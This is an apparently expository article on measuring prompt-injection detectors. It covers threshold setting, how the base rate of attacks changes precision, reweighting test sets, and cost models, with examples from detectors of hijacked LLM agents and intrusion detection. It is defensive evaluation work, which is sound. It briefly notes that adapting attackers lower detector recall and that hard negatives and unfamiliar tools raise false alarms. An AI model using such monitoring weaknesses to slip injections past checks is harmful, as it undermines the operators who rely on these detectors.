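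Jacob and colleagues set PromptShield's thresholds on the test set, and say in their paper that they should have used the validation set. They set the other detectors' thresholds the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the recall figures show what each detector could do with a well-placed threshold, and an operator without labelled test data might not find one as good. The problem is probably small at 1% FPR and larger at 0.05%, where at most about 12 benign prompts can have scored above the threshold.

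Setting the threshold on separate data doesn't guarantee the target rate either. If a developer places the threshold at the third-highest of 300 benign scores, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.4%. With the 24th-highest of 2,400 scores, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.4%. Both ranges assume that the prompts are independent and that new ones come from the same source. If the detector will screen tool outputs, the benign validation data should be tool outputs too.

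When a developer tunes the threshold for accuracy or F1, the best threshold depends on the share of attacks in the validation set. Lowering the threshold improves accuracy only if it catches more additional attacks than it adds false alarms. This often happens when half the prompts are attacks, so the best threshold is fairly low. With 100 benign prompts per attack, the same change would add far more false alarms, and the best threshold would be higher.

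Shire and Kim tuned the threshold of ProtectAI's second detector for F1 on a validation set with 51% attacks. The best threshold was 0.002, far below the default of 0.5. Recall on the main test rose from 85.8% to 91.3%, but the false-positive rate on hard negatives rose from 21.6% to 32.2%. An operator with mostly benign traffic would probably not want that trade-off. Choosing a threshold for a target false-positive rate avoids the problem, because that threshold depends only on the benign prompts.

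### Thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904

The best threshold can also vary between copies of the same detector. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed. For each copy, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1 on the validation set. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. DistilBERT's thresholds ranged from 0.112 to 0.664, while the threshold for a simpler word-frequency model was 0.518 every time.

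The five DeBERTa copies performed almost identically on the test set, with an average F1 of 0.988 and a standard deviation of 0.0008. F1 was nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, so tiny differences decided which threshold gave the highest F1. This is expected of a detector that scores most prompts close to 0 or 1, because moving the threshold through the middle of the range changes few decisions.

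A published threshold such as 0.904 is therefore of little use for another copy of the detector, and a developer who retrains a model should set its threshold again. If the F1 curve is flat, the developer can also choose a threshold for some other reason, such as fewer false alarms, while lowering F1 very little.

That room to adjust the threshold wasn't enough to solve the problem with hard negatives. Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and flagged at most 10% of the hard negatives from public collections. No threshold met both conditions for any of the five DeBERTa copies. The lowest false-positive rates they could reach while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher averaged 22.6%. In one copy, 32.1% of all the hard negatives scored 0.9 or higher, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would also miss many attacks.

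Adjusting the scores with temperature scaling doesn't help either. This standard method divides the values underlying a model's scores by a constant, so that the scores behave more like true probabilities. It roughly halved the calibration error of Shire and Kim's detectors, but they still flagged the same hard negatives at a threshold of 0.5. Temperature scaling makes scores more or less extreme without changing their order or moving any across 0.5. The ROC area, the precision-recall area and recall at 1% FPR depend only on the order, so they stay the same too.

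### Using two thresholds

Some systems use two thresholds instead of one. They pass prompts with low scores, block those with high scores, and send the rest to a slower, more capable reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. They used 2,000 examples to set the two thresholds and another 1,000 to calibrate the reviewer, all separate from the final test.

To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send at least 91.9% of prompts for review, whether the first detector was Jev or either version of Prompt Guard 2. At that point, it also blocked between 41% and 46% of benign prompts.

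The reviewer's own threshold caused much of the trouble. Lan and colleagues chose 0.0527 to avoid missed attacks. On the calibration examples, that threshold missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the benign prompts. A higher threshold would block fewer benign prompts, but it might never bring the miss rate down to 1%. A test of such a system should therefore report its overall miss rate and false-positive rate, and the share of prompts sent for review.

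## Converting test results to the rate of attacks in real use

In the test on 1,000 prompts, 81% of detector A's flags and 60% of detector B's were attacks. But a tenth of those prompts were attacks, probably far more than most applications receive. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, so the base rate is 0.1%. If both detectors keep the recall and false-positive rate (FPR) they had in the test, the results are:

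| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 100 | 39 | 90 |
| False alarms, of 99,900 benign prompts | 999 | 6,660 |
| Total flags | 1,038 | 6,750 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 1.3% |

About one in 27 of A's flags would be an attack, compared with one in 75 of B's. Each detector catches as many attacks as it did in the test, but there are 111 times as many benign prompts and so 111 times as many false alarms.

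### Bayes' rule for precision

The general formula is

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR)

where b is the base rate. The numerator is the share of all inputs that are caught attacks, and the denominator adds the share that are false alarms. This is a form of Bayes' rule. It converts the chance that the detector flags an attack into the chance that a flagged input is an attack.

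A version with ratios is easier to use by hand:

attacks caught per false alarm = attacks per benign input × (recall / FPR)

Recall divided by FPR is 39 for A and 13.5 for B. Most of A's flags are therefore correct only if there is more than one attack for every 39 benign inputs, which means attacks make up more than 2.5% of all inputs. For B, the threshold is one attack for every 13.5 benign inputs, or 6.9%.

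At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector that catches 90% of attacks needs an FPR of about 0.09% for half its flags to be correct, and few detectors come close to that. In the comparison by Jacob and colleagues, at an FPR of 0.1%, PromptShield caught 65.3% of attacks and the first version of Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. At this base rate, their precision would be about 40% and 9%, respectively.

### Why people overlook the base rate

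Kahneman and Tversky (1972) proposed in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people often predict by resemblance. They judge how well a description fits a category and pay little attention to how common the category is. In an experiment they published in 1973, participants read short descriptions of people and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. Some participants believed that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. The odds that a given person was an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high for the first set of participants. Tversky and Kahneman report in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that both sets gave essentially the same probabilities.

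In 1978 Casscells and colleagues told 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. The most common answer was 95%. Only 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer, which is about 2% if the test catches every case. Among 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who was ill and about 50 who weren't.

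Counts like these make the problem easier. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 that students reasoned correctly on 16% of such problems when the figures were percentages and on 46% when they were counts. In an earlier experiment with the engineers and lawyers, reported in *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) found that participants' answers came closer to Bayes' rule when they drew the descriptions at random themselves. Psychologists still disagree about how general base-rate neglect is, but these results are a good reason to report a detector's expected catches and false alarms as counts.

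Readers may also misunderstand the rates themselves. Berwick, Fineberg and Weinstein, in *When Doctors Meet Numbers*, gave a questionnaire to 281 medical students and doctors and found that they often disagreed about what "false-positive rate" meant. Security researchers have a similar problem with "false alarm rate". Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers that used the term for quite different quantities. For detector B on the original test, some of these would be:

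| What the paper means by "false alarm rate" | Value for B |
|---|---|
| False alarms as a share of benign inputs | 6.7% |
| False alarms as a share of flags | 40% |
| Missed attacks as a share of attacks | 10% |
| The average of the first and third | 8.3% |

Only the first belongs in the formula for precision. Using the 40% instead would give B a precision of 0.2% rather than 1.3% at a base rate of 0.1%.

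### Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection

The best-known warning about base rates in computer security concerns intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, where computers write 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions occur each day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so he grouped the records in tens, which gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

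With an FPR of one in 1,000, the system raises about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it catches both of the day's intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. With an FPR of one in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that FPR, about 58% of its alarms are still correct.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful an intrusion detection system can be. When attacks are rare, halving recall reduces precision about as much as doubling the false-positive rate. But the recall of usable detectors varies only a few-fold, while their false-positive rates can differ by a factor of a thousand.

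The calculation also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

The prompts that a detector passes create the opposite problem, because a low base rate makes the detector look better than it is. At a base rate of 0.1%, 99.94% of the prompts that A passes are benign, but 99.9% of all prompts were benign before filtering, and A misses 61 of the 100 attacks.

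In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson considered evidence that existing systems could already achieve low false-alarm rates, but was not convinced because their developers had received training data very similar to the test data.

### The same mistake in later security research

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors. One was the base-rate fallacy, which they define as ignoring a large imbalance between the classes when interpreting results. They give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign inputs. With 100 benign inputs per attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

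The reviewers found the fallacy fully present in 10% of the 30 selected papers. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% agreed that it was frequent in security research. The survey result reflects the authors' impression of the whole field, so the two percentages measure different things.

Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall when attacks are rare. They warn that these scores can mislead if the test set contains too many attacks, and suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for such cases. But MCC also depends on the share of attacks, so converting the results to a realistic base rate deals with the problem more directly.

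### Precision on PIDS-Bench at three base rates

Shire and Kim did this conversion for their DeBERTa and DistilBERT detectors, which both had F1 scores above 0.98 on the main test. Their precision at three base rates would be:

| Benign inputs per attack | DeBERTa's precision | DistilBERT's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 99 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 999 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

With one attack per 999 benign inputs, about 13 of every 14 flags from the better detector would be false alarms.

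DistilBERT and detector A have nearly identical precision at all three base rates, because each has a recall about 39 times its FPR. But A misses 61% of attacks, while DistilBERT caught at least 96% of each of the six kinds of attack in the main test. Precision doesn't show this difference, so a report that converts precision to a realistic base rate should also give recall.

DeBERTa's results imply an FPR of about 1.3% on the benign prompts in the main test. It flagged about a third of the security-related prompts from public collections. If such prompts made up 2% of an application's benign inputs and the rest resembled those in the main test, the overall FPR would be about 1.9%. With 999 benign inputs per attack, precision would then fall from 7% to about 5%.

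### Carrying over error rates instead of precision

A study of financial data provides an unusually direct test of Bayes' rule. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran a detector that looks for sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures, as a way of finding official economic announcements. Because they had an independent list of the announcements, they could check every detection. They ran the same detector on three sets of dates:

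| Dates searched | Number of dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month, for jobs figures | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month, for inflation figures | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The detector's precision on the third set was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' rule. Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two sets might have expected 95.5%, its average precision on those sets.

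This prediction used the third set's own base rate and recall, which a user would often not know in advance. The FPR came from a separate estimate that the detector would flag 36.1% of dates with only random price movements. The published counts imply that recall fell from about 90% on the first set to 68% on the second and 66% on the third. With the average recall from the first two sets, the formula would have predicted a precision of about 20%, which is still close.

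The perfect precision on the first set also gave no information about false alarms. Every date in that set had an announcement, so even a detector that would flag over a third of uneventful dates could have perfect precision on it.

### Reweighting the test results

A tester can also convert results by giving each test prompt a weight:

weight of an attack = b / π

weight of a benign prompt = (1 − b) / (1 − π)

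Converting the original test from 10% attacks to 0.1% means weighting each attack by 0.01 and each benign prompt by 1.11. For precision, this is equivalent to the formula Siblini and colleagues use with a reference prevalence, but the same weights also work for accuracy and other scores calculated from true and false positives and negatives.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) used an equivalent method for detectors that read the record of tool calls from an agent's completed session and judge whether an injection has taken control of the agent. The paper audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

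For their own tests, they calculated recall and false positive rate at every threshold and used Bayes' rule to find the precision at a chosen base rate. They then averaged these precisions, weighting each by the recall gained at that threshold. This gives the version of average precision that Siblini and colleagues proposed, with the expected base rate as the reference prevalence.

The alternative to reweighting is to remove attacks from the test set until their share matches the base rate. One of the test sets had 831 attacked sessions and 825 others, so matching a base rate of 2% would leave only about 17 attacked sessions. Abbasi and colleagues used this method in an earlier version of their study, and it gave one detector a confidence interval 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting.

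### When recall and the false-positive rate change

These conversions assume that recall and FPR stay fixed when the base rate changes. This is reasonable if the kinds of attacks and benign inputs in real use, and the mix of kinds within each class, are similar to those in the test set. But attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall.

Abbasi and colleagues show how much the benign inputs matter. One of their detectors is a simple statistical model that uses the names of the tools and features such as the length of the session. It caught 77.1% of attacked sessions. Its precision at a base rate of 2% depended heavily on the other sessions:

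| Benign sessions | FPR | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary sessions, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision triples from the last row to the first, about the same increase that tripling the base rate would produce. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the benign inputs.

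Unfamiliar tools had a larger effect. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names during testing to simulate tools the detector had not seen in training. With every name hidden, the simple model's FPR rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. Even if it then caught every attack, its precision at a base rate of 2% would be at most 3%. The FPR of a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, which would reduce its precision from 23.8% to at most 2.7%. Someone who applied the formula with the original rates would have greatly overestimated precision.

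Randomly hiding some tool names during training can reduce this problem. When the researchers trained the neural network this way, its FPR stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% no matter how many names they hid in the test.

Testing on a different benchmark also changed the rates. Abbasi and colleagues trained the simple model on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and tested it on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. It flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Its precision would therefore be about the same as the base rate, as it would be if sessions were flagged at random.

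AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model to judge an agent's actions, did better because it needed no training on either benchmark. But its false positive rate still varied. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of benign sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3% of sessions without an attack in AgentDrift. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 32% at the AgentDojo rate and 5.4% at the AgentDrift rate. The 32% estimate has a wide interval, from 20% to 59%, partly because there were only 392 benign sessions.

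Before converting a published result, an operator should replace its false positive rate with one measured on the application's own traffic. Recall is harder to replace, so the estimate of missed attacks is usually less certain than the estimate of false alarms.

### Counting prompts, tool outputs or tasks

Recall, FPR and the base rate must all use the same unit. A detector inside an agent may screen many tool outputs during a single task. If it flags a share FPR of clean outputs and its errors are independent, then

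share of clean tasks flagged = 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

where n is the number of outputs screened in each task. With 20 outputs, detector A's FPR of 1% per output means that it flags 18% of clean tasks. B flags 75%. If false alarms tend to occur together in the same tasks, these shares will be lower.

Combining a base rate per task with a detector's rates per output can make precision look much higher than it is. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, in one of its 20 outputs. Combining this base rate with A's rates per output gives a precision of 3.8%. But A would flag about 182 of the 999 clean tasks, and it would have about a 50% chance of flagging the attacked one, sometimes because of a false alarm on a harmless output, so only about 0.3% of the flagged tasks would contain an attack.

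Axelsson's result also depends on the unit used to count false alarms. If the FPR of one in 100,000 applied to each log record instead of each group of ten, the system would raise about ten false alarms a day instead of one. If it caught both intrusions, precision would fall from two thirds to one sixth.

In an extreme example, Erbacher estimated that a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011 handled about 120 million packets, or small pieces of network traffic, per hour. A detector that raised a false alarm on 0.37% of them would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, checking them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift. Grouping the packets into connections would reduce this number, and Erbacher acknowledges that counting by session is less of a problem. A report should state what one alert covers before estimating the work of checking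 alerts.

### Including the cost of each error

Precision alone can't tell an operator whether a detector is worth using, because it doesn't include the harm from missed attacks. A simple formula for the expected cost per input is

expected cost = b × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

B's lead over A in recall is nine times its excess in FPR, so B costs less than A when

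cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − b) / (9 × b)

At a base rate of 10%, B is better if a miss does more harm than one false alarm. At 1%, a miss must do more harm than 11 false alarms for B to be better, and at 0.1%, more than 111.

The operator could also use no detector. For 100,000 prompts at a base rate of 0.1%, with one false alarm as the unit of cost, the totals are:

| Cost of a miss | No detector | Detector A | Detector B | Cheapest |
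|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,609 | 6,760 | No detector |
| 50 | 5,000 | 4,049 | 7,160 | A |
| 200 | 20,000 | 13,199 | 8,660 | B |

The same formula gives the minimum precision a detector needs to be better than nothing:

minimum precision = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the minimum is 50%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the minimum is about 1%, and both A and B exceed it at a base rate of 0.1%.

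The harm assigned to a miss should be averaged over all missed injections, including those the model ignores. If the model follows one missed injection in ten, and each one it follows does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the average miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms. A would then cause slightly less total harm than B.

### When flags are cheap to review

Low precision may be acceptable if checking a flag costs very little. At a base rate of 0.1%, one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 prompts, A flags 1,038, which include 39 of the 100 attacks, or about one attack in 27 flags. If a second model can check each flag for one cent, the whole review costs about $10 for A and $68 for B. B catches 51 more attacks, which would be well worth the extra money for most operators.

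The argument is weaker when people review the flags. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, A's flags would take about 87 hours to check and B's about 563. Some researchers reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher objects that this "is never validated". Test reports rarely examine what the false alarms look like or how long people take to dismiss them.

Reviewers who see many false alarms may also stop paying attention. Axelsson mentions old security advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms. If reviewers dismiss real attacks along with the false alarms, the detector and reviewers together will have lower recall than the detector had in testing.

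A quick review also doesn't help if the system has already blocked a legitimate request. The harm from a false alarm then includes interrupting the user, even if the reviewer needs only a second to correct it.

An operator can sometimes wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies such policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and A screens two prompts from each account. If A's errors were independent, about 60% of the accounts with two flags would belong to attackers, compared with 3.8% of accounts flagged after screening only one prompt. But A would flag both prompts from only 15% of the attackers, and waiting for the second prompt could give an attacker time to succeed.

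### When the base rate is unknown

Operators can try to estimate the base rate from the share of inputs that a detector flags:

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

This works poorly when attacks are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, A flags 1.038% of prompts. A's true FPR is 1%. If the operator believes it is 0.9%, the estimated base rate is 0.36%, and if they believe it is 1.04%, the estimate is below zero. The operator would need to know the FPR to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

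It is usually better to report results for several base rates. For every 100,000 inputs, detectors A and B would give:

| Base rate | Attacks missed by A / B | False alarms from A / B | Precision of A / B | B costs less if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 610 / 100 | 990 / 6,600 | 28% / 12% | 11 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 61 / 10 | 999 / 6,660 | 3.8% / 1.3% | 111 false alarms |
| 0.01% | 6 / 1 | 1,000 / 6,666 | 0.4% / 0.1% | 1,111 false alarms |

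The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, so an operator can estimate the workload without knowing the base rate. When the base rate changes tenfold, precision also changes about tenfold, except at the highest rates.

Uncertainty in the test results also makes the precision estimate uncertain. The intervals for A's recall and FPR were 30% to 49% and 0.5% to 1.9%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision is 1.6% with the lowest recall and highest FPR, and 8.9% with the highest recall and lowest FPR. A report could print this range next to the 3.8%.

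The range of base rates should suit the application. For an agent that reads public web pages, the range might start at the rate found in the web crawl, about eight known injections per million pages, where A's precision would be about 0.03%. It should also include a much higher rate for periods when someone is attacking the application.

The operator may not need to narrow the range of base rates further. If a miss is as harmful as 2,000 false alarms, B is the least harmful choice at all three base rates in the table. If a miss is only as harmful as 50, B is the least harmful choice at 1%, A at 0.1%, and using no detector at 0.01%, so a better estimate of the base rate would be worth getting.
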